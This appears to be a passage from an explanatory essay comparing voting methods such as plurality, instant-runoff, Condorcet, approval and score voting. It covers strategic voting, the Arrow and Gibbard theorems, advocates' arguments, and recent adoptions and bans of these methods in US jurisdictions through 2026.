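Borda was easy to exploit, even for small networks. With preferences drawn at random, large enough networks learned to exploit all eight ranked methods in the study knowing only who won each two-way race. Under instant-runoff, they gained much less than a voter with perfect information would have. Minimax and Split Cycle were the hardest to exploit overall. When voters and candidates had positions on two issues, even the best networks could not gain by voting strategically under either method.

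The result favors Holliday and Pacuit's own proposal, Split Cycle, but minimax, a much older method, did equally well. This finding does not contradict the studies in which instant-runoff is the most resistant method. Those studies test whether a large group that knew every ballot could change the outcome, while the networks represent a single voter with a poll. A town choosing a mayor and a board choosing its chair may therefore reasonably draw different conclusions.

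### How satisfied voters are with the winner

Advocates of rated methods often prefer to ask how good the winners are. In the score election with three voters, A totals 24 points, B 26 and C 0. If these scores are the voters' true utilities, researchers can judge the election of A in several ways. Green-Armytage and colleagues count it as a failure because B has the highest total. Warren Smith measures regret, the difference between the best total and the winner's, which is 2 points here. Jameson Quinn uses voter satisfaction efficiency, a scale on which the best candidate rates 100 percent and the average result of a random choice rates 0. A random choice averages 16⅔ points here, so A's election rates about 79 percent.

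Honest score voting without rescaling is perfect by any of these measures, because by definition it elects the candidate with the highest total. Much of this advantage disappears once voters rescale their scores. In the German data, score voting with rescaling elects the best candidate 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.4 percent for Borda, 94.5 percent for instant-runoff and 90.3 percent for plurality. So if voters are honest and use the whole scale, replacing plurality seems to matter more than choosing among the other three methods.

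Which ranked method does best on honest ballots depends on the model. With a single issue, Condorcet methods elect the best candidate more often than positional methods such as Borda, which award points by position on the ballot. In the other five sets of simulations, a positional method came first or tied for first. In *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?*, Tideman and Plassmann (2014) used a spatial model designed to resemble actual elections. The best of their 14 methods tended to be Black's, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. But in the German data a group could manipulate Black's method in 23 percent of elections, so its record with honest voters is a less reliable guide to how it would perform in practice.

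Strategic voting doesn't always lower satisfaction. Equal Vote, an organization that campaigns for STAR voting, notes that plurality gives better results overall if all voters are strategic. For example, in the election with 21 voters, C's six supporters can keep 13 voters from getting their last choice by voting for B.

For rated methods, the effect of strategy depends mainly on who is strategic. Smith, who advocates score voting, reported in *Range voting* that score voting left less regret than every other method he tried, both when all voters were honest and when all were strategic. The simulations with Netflix and American election data instead assumed that only one group is strategic, and that it elects the candidate with the lowest total among those it can elect. Instant-runoff and its close relatives then lost at most 2 percent of the difference between the best and worst candidates'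 totals, less than any other method, including score voting. A group that exaggerates alone gains extra influence that nothing offsets, whereas exaggerations partly cancel out when everyone exaggerates, as they did when the three voters' scores turned into a majority vote between A and B.

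## Which theorem should guide voting reform

Almost everyone who studies voting methods wants to replace plurality, but they disagree about the replacement. In the simplest version of the dispute, one side cites Arrow's theorem in favor of score and approval voting and the other cites Gibbard's theorem against them, though the leading advocates mostly rely on other arguments.

### The case from Arrow's theorem

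Arrow's theorem shows that every ranked method without a dictator fails at least one of his other conditions. Rated methods can meet restated versions of those conditions, so their advocates argue that reformers should choose a rated method. They often add that Arrow himself spoke well of such methods in 2012.

Smith favors score voting but relies on Arrow's theorem less than one might expect. He writes that the theorem is "not nearly as important as it at first seems", because he considers the independence condition a mistake once voters can report utilities. Suppose 51 of 100 voters value A at 10 and B at 0, and the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 99. B is worth 4,851 points in total and A only 510, so Smith thinks B should win. If the 51 valued A at 100, A would be worth 5,100 points and should win, even though no voter's preferred candidate has changed.

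This is a better argument than pointing out that score voting falls outside the theorem, because it gives a reason to reject Arrow's original condition. But it assumes that the 10 and the 99 are on a common scale and that voters report them honestly, and Arrow's theorem doesn't address either assumption.

Aaron Hamlin founded the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Voting method reform in the US* (2022), he says that Arrow's theorem covers only ranked methods, but he also thinks that checking methods against a list of criteria is of limited use. A list doesn't show how often a method fails or how bad the resulting winner is. His loose description of Arrow's criteria includes a rule that a candidate supported by more than half the voters should win. Arrow had no such condition, and score voting violates it if "support"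 means a first preference. In the earlier three-voter score election, B wins although two voters like A best.

Hamlin prefers approval voting mainly because of problems with ranked ballots, not because of either theorem. A voter may rank second a candidate she likes or one she can barely tolerate, and the ballot doesn't show which. Marking the acceptable candidates is also much easier than ranking twenty of them. He first favored instant-runoff voting, then Condorcet methods, then score voting, and settled on approval voting because it seemed to perform almost as well as score voting and was simpler.

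William Poundstone's book *Gaming the Vote* brought score voting to a wider public. His shorter article, *A Test Drive of Voting Methods*, barely mentions Arrow and relies instead on simulations by the computer scientist Ka-Ping Yee. Yee placed 100,000 imaginary voters on a map of two political issues, with most voters near a center of opinion, and had each vote honestly for nearby candidates. He moved the center around the map and recorded who won. In one simulation, two similar candidates face a third who is far away. The more central of the two similar candidates can win under approval voting, but under plurality and instant-runoff voting he can't win even when the center of opinion is exactly at his position.

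These results count against instant-runoff voting, but not against ranked methods in general. Yee's maps for Condorcet methods, which are also ranked, look almost the same as his maps for approval voting. Arrow's theorem applies to both instant-runoff and Condorcet methods, so it can't explain why one does badly here and the other does well. Yee also assumed that each approval voter approves of every candidate within a fixed distance, whoever is running. Real voters could adjust their standards to the candidates running, which could bring spoilers back.

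### The case from Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard's theorem applies to every kind of ballot, so on this view, how people vote when they badly want to win matters more than whether they rank or rate the candidates.

Steven Hill, who supports instant-runoff voting, makes the practical version of this argument in *Electoral Games People Play* (2008), a review of Poundstone's book. Without mentioning the theorem, he imagines a voter in the 2008 Democratic primary who strongly prefers Barack Obama but also likes Hillary Clinton. If she approves of both, she may help Clinton defeat Obama. Hill expects Obama to tell his supporters to approve only of him, and Clinton to do the same, which would turn approval voting back into plurality. He expects the same of score voting. As evidence he cites bloc voting, an American method for filling several seats at once, in which many voters use only one of their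 votes.

Hill's prediction is plausible for supporters of the two leading candidates, but a voter whose favorite has no chance has reason to approve of a second candidate. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader who preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush would have had good reason to approve of both Nader and Gore. If supporters of the frontrunners approve of one candidate and supporters of minor candidates approve of two, minor candidates no longer take votes from the frontrunners as they do under plurality voting. Hill's argument is strongest when three candidates are all in contention, as in the New York Senate race of 1970.

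Gibbard's theorem doesn't favor Hill's preferred method either. Hamlin points to the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, where supporters of instant-runoff voting had told people it was always safe to rank their favorite first. Many conservative voters ranked the Republican first, and the Progressive, whom they liked least, won. If enough of them had ranked the Democrat first, he would have won. Gibbard's theorem implies that every acceptable method that doesn't use chance can produce elections like this, in which some voters regret an honest ballot. To choose a method, we need to know how common such elections are and what voters have to do to avoid a bad result.

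If everyone's preferences were public and nobody could lie, majority preferences could still form a cycle, so Arrow's problem would remain, whereas Gibbard's would disappear because officials could cast each voter's honest ballot for her. Some people in online forums nevertheless argue that strategy must be the real subject of Arrow's theorem too, because Gibbard's theorem applies to both ranked and rated methods. They confuse the subject of Arrow's theorem with its use in Gibbard's proof.

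One example in the same discussions is a small group that gains so much from exploiting a larger one that its scores outweigh everyone else's. If the group exaggerates its gains, the problem is strategic voting. But if its members really care that much, every ballot is honest and score voting is working as designed. The objection is then to adding up utilities at all, and a strategy-proof way of collecting them would not resolve it.

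### Criteria that neither theorem supplies

Other reformers choose a method by a criterion found in neither theorem. Hill wants a method to satisfy later-no-harm, which means that ranking or rating a second choice never helps to defeat a voter's favorite. Hamlin wants a method in which voters never gain from favorite betrayal. Supporters of Condorcet methods want the Condorcet winner elected whenever there is one.

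The earlier 100-voter election shows how these criteria conflict. Forty voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, A, C.

- Instant-runoff voting elects A. Her supporters could safely rank B second, because the counters never look at a second choice while the first is still in the race. Under approval voting, A also wins if everyone approves only of their favorite, with 40 votes. But if 16 of A's supporters approve of B as well, B has 41 and A loses.
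- C's supporters rank C first under instant-runoff voting and get A, their last choice. Under approval voting they can approve of both C and B. If everyone else approves only of their favorite, B beats A by 60 to 40, and C's supporters haven't had to desert C.
- B is the Condorcet winner, but only a Condorcet method guarantees that she wins.

Later-no-harm protects a voter's favorite candidate but doesn't always protect the voter. C's supporters can't hurt C by ranking B second, but they can hurt themselves by ranking C first. Instant-runoff voting meets the criterion because it ignores a voter's second choice until their first is eliminated, which is also why B loses here despite being acceptable to everyone. Hill accepts something like this tradeoff. He argues that choosing a method means choosing values, and that instant-runoff winners have "a strong core of supporters" as well as broad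 support.

Hill argued in 2008 that reformers should judge voting methods by real elections instead of mathematical paradoxes. He wrote that thousands of instant-runoff elections had produced no evidence that ranking a winner higher could make her lose. Hill was right that this paradox is uncommon, but it appeared in Burlington's March 2009 election, and Graham-Squire and McCune have since found a few American cases.

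Hamlin's organization has tried to measure how well voting methods work by surveying voters. In a study of the 2016 presidential election, it asked respondents to vote by several methods and then to rate honestly, from 0 to 5, how much they wanted each candidate to win. The results under score and approval voting came close to the average honest ratings, while those under instant-runoff voting were much further away. He reports similar findings for approval voting from surveys in Fargo and St. Louis, where the method was in use.

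The comparison favors rated methods from the start, because the honest ratings are a kind of score ballot. A Condorcet advocate would instead compare each result with the head-to-head majorities. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, also objected that people answering a survey about an unfamiliar method have little reason to vote strategically, and might learn to do so once real elections depended on it. The surveys in Fargo and St. Louis partly address this objection, but voters in both cities were still new to the method.

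How often each method fails can't settle the choice on its own either, because the methods that best resist strategic voting by large groups are not the ones that best resist it by a single voter who has seen a poll. Reformers still have to decide which kind of failure worries them more.

### Riker and Mackie on the popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker drew the more radical conclusion that we can't learn the will of the people from election results. He was arguing against the populist view that an election reveals what the people want and that officials should carry it out. As the example of the 21 voters shows, the same preferences can produce different winners under different voting methods. Arrow's theorem shows that each of these methods violates some condition of fairness or consistency, so Riker saw no basis for calling one of them correct. And by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite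 theorem, we can't be sure that the ballots contain the voters' real preferences.

Riker knew that majority vote between two candidates avoids these problems. But somebody has to reduce the field to two, and he thought much of the real decision happens at that stage. He still valued elections because they let voters remove officials. He called this the liberal view of voting and associated it with James Madison.

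Mackie's reply in *Democracy Defended* (2003) was mostly empirical. He reexamined Riker's historical cases, many of them from the American disputes over slavery before the Civil War. He argued that nearly all the cycles Riker had found depended on mistakes about people's preferences, and that reasonable voting methods usually give the same result when voters' preferences resemble those of real electorates.

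Barbaro and Kurella's surveys support Mackie on cycles. Riker's point about conflicting methods is stronger if we compare plurality with the alternatives, since the Condorcet winner fairly often loses under plurality. But the alternatives agree with each other much more often, and instant-runoff voting almost always elected the Condorcet winner in the American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune examined. This looks more like a reason to stop using plurality than to doubt that elections mean anything.

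In 1986, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn pointed out a further difficulty with Riker's own position. If election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of an official. Riker asked only that voters be able to remove officials sometimes. But the threat of removal gives an official a reason to behave well only if offending the voters makes her more likely to lose. If it does, the result carries some information about what the voters want, even if it can't identify a unique popular will.

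His argument is more convincing when majorities form a cycle, as they did among the three leading candidates in Minneapolis in 2021, because no winner can then claim that a majority preferred her to each rival. The theorems give good reason to be modest about such results, but they don't show that most elections produce cycles.

### What the disagreement is about

Much of the dispute between supporters of ranked and rated methods comes from different ideas of what a ballot is. In an extreme example from Smith, 999 voters score A above B by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one voter gives B a 1 and A a 0. The 999 give A a lead of 0.999 points, which is less than the one voter's full point for B, so B wins. If the scores measure how much each person stands to gain, this is the right result, and Smith defends it. If a ballot is only a signal of which candidate the voter wants elected, it is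 absurd for one person to outvote 999.

In a real election, the 999 voters would probably use the whole scale, and A would win easily. The example therefore bears more on the purpose of score voting than on its likely results. A supporter who expects voters to use only the top and bottom scores can still defend the method as a flexible way to support several candidates, but not as a measure of satisfaction.

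Approval ballots raise the same question in a milder form. Hamlin grants that voters draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates in different places, and that the line depends partly on the race. He still thinks it is useful to know what percentage of voters supported each candidate, especially for losing candidates, because a candidate with new ideas who gets 1 percent of the vote under plurality may have far more support than that. Approval totals probably show this support better than plurality totals. But if voters draw the line with the frontrunners in mind, the totals also reflect who else was running.

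The camps also disagree about which kind of strategic voting is worse. An instant-runoff voter has to think about strategy less often than an approval or score voter, but when she does, she may have to rank another candidate above her favorite. People who want honest voting to be easy will tend to prefer instant-runoff voting, and people who object to abandoning a favorite will prefer rated ballots. Neither theorem implies that one problem is worse than the other.

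It is also hard to say whether spoilers or strategic voting do more harm, because voters often act strategically to prevent spoilers. Poundstone estimates that spoilers probably decided at least five US presidential elections since 1828, or about 11 percent of them. That figure leaves out elections in which people deserted a minor candidate before she could become a spoiler. In 2008, classmates who supported the same health care reform as Hamlin told him they planned to vote for primary candidates who opposed it, because they thought the candidates who supported it couldn't win. An election like this may have no spoiler, yet the results understate support for the reform.

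### The theorems in campaigns

Campaigners mostly cite Arrow's theorem as a reason to look beyond ranked ballots. Yee, for instance, read about it after Berkeley adopted instant-runoff voting in 2004, and tried to persuade his student residence to use approval voting. The residents rejected the idea and later adopted a Condorcet method, which is ranked. Hamlin complains that people also misuse the theorem by concluding that there is no point in changing their voting method, since none is perfect. He says he saw Arrow correct this mistake several times. The theorem doesn't show that all ranked methods are equally bad.

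In recent campaigns over election laws, politicians and organizers have argued mainly about simplicity, trust and majority support. Vice President JD Vance told reporters in October 2026 that "the person who wins the most votes should win" (Skinner, 2026, *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting*). This only restates the plurality rule, which can elect the candidate most voters like least.

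Oberstaedt and Buskey (2026), who support instant-runoff voting, write in *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row* for FairVote that the method has "ensured majority winners" in Alaska. It ensures a majority only of the ballots that still count in the last round. When Mary Peltola won in August 2022, her final total was 48 percent of the first-round votes for the three candidates. Opponents emphasize the ballots that drop out in this way, but plurality voting also ignores what such voters think of the two leaders.

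FairVote's account of the November 2026 elections includes a good example of what instant-runoff voting adds and what it leaves out. Sumpter (2026), in *A big night for ranked choice voting*, gives early totals for the chair of the county commission in Multnomah County, Oregon:

| Candidate | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon Singleton | 101,878 | 115,854 |
| Julia Brim-Edwards | 69,424 | 90,130 |
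| Sharon Meieran | 44,860 | Eliminated |
| Write-ins | 591 | Eliminated |

Sumpter emphasizes the 34,682 voters who had supported an eliminated candidate and still helped choose between the last two. Plurality voting would have given them no say in that choice. But the counters never used the second choices of the 171,302 people who ranked one of the finalists first, about 79 percent of the total, so Hamlin is right that instant-runoff voting ignores much of what voters write. We would need the full ballots, not just these totals, to tell whether Meieran would have beaten either finalist head-to-head.

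### Adoptions and bans by late 2026

Instant-runoff voting, known in the United States as ranked-choice voting, has been adopted there far more widely than rival reforms. Alaskans voted to keep it in November 2026, the second time they had defeated a repeal (Lopez 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). Longmont in Colorado and Irvine in California adopted it in the same election, while Honolulu rejected it. By Oberstaedt and Buskey's count, 51 cities, counties and states now use it, up from 10 cities in 2016.

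Opposition has grown as well. North Dakota became the 15th state to ban the method in April 2025, and Skinner counted 19 by October 2026. Griffiths (2026), in *It's Official*, reports that the Republican National Committee had already banned it from its presidential nominations, and that the Democrats' rules committee approved a similar ban for 2028 and sent it to the full committee for a vote in August 2026. One Democratic supporter of the ban argued that the method is meant for electing a single winner, whereas Democratic primaries award delegates to every candidate with more than 15 percent. Unlike most of the complaints about confusion, this argument addresses whether the method fits the task.

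North Dakota has banned approval voting, ending its use in Fargo, one of the two American cities best known for it. Fargo adopted the system in 2018 after crowded races in which candidates won with small shares of the vote. According to Gall (2025), in *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, the city used it in three elections, and winners' support rose from about 17 percent in 2018 to about 45 percent in 2024. These figures may exaggerate the improvement. If each voter in 2018 marked two names for two seats, 17 percent of the votes would mean support from 34 percent of voters. Approval voting also raises totals simply by letting people mark more names, even if they like the candidates no better than before.

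Governor Doug Burgum vetoed a ban on Fargo's approval voting system in 2023, calling it state overreach. In April 2025 his successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), which prohibits both approval and ranked-choice voting. Armstrong said that the state needed a "consistent, efficient and easy-to-understand voter experience", as quoted in The Federalist's *North Dakota Becomes 15th State To Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting In Elections* (2025). Consistency is a reason to use a single method across the state, but ease of use is a weak objection to approval voting, because its ballot differs from a plurality ballot only in allowing more marks. Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, said that residents had liked the system but that the city accepted the decision, according to iNFOnews.ca's *North Dakota governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's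 unusual voting system*. Reform Fargo, a local campaign group, wants to overturn the ban. Fargo held its first city election after the ban in June 2026 and elected a new mayor, Josh Boschee.

St. Louis adopted approval voting in 2020, three years after a mayoral primary that the winner took with 32 percent. Voters there approve of as many candidates as they like in a nonpartisan primary, and the top two go on to a runoff. Missouri's ban on ranked-choice voting in 2024 left this system in place. The two mayoral primaries held so far offer a test of Hill's prediction:

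| Primary | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 57% | 46% | 39% | 14% | 156% |
| March 2025 | 68% | 33% | 25% | 14% | 140% |

The sums imply that voters approved of about 1.6 candidates on average in 2021 and 1.4 in 2025. If nobody approved of all four, at least 28 percent of voters in 2021 and 20 percent in 2025 must have approved of more than one. So approval voting didn't turn into plurality voting in St. Louis, though many voters may have marked only one name. The runoff makes this an easier test than the one Hill had in mind, because a voter can help her second choice reach the top two without necessarily pushing her favorite out.

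Approval voting has done badly when voters could choose instant-runoff voting instead. In 2022 Seattle asked its voters whether to change the city's primaries and, if so, which of the two methods to use. A narrow majority wanted a change, and about three quarters of those who answered the second question chose instant-runoff voting. Score-based methods have had even less success. Voters in Lane County, Oregon, narrowly rejected STAR voting in 2018, and Eugene, the county's largest city, rejected it by about two to one in 2024.
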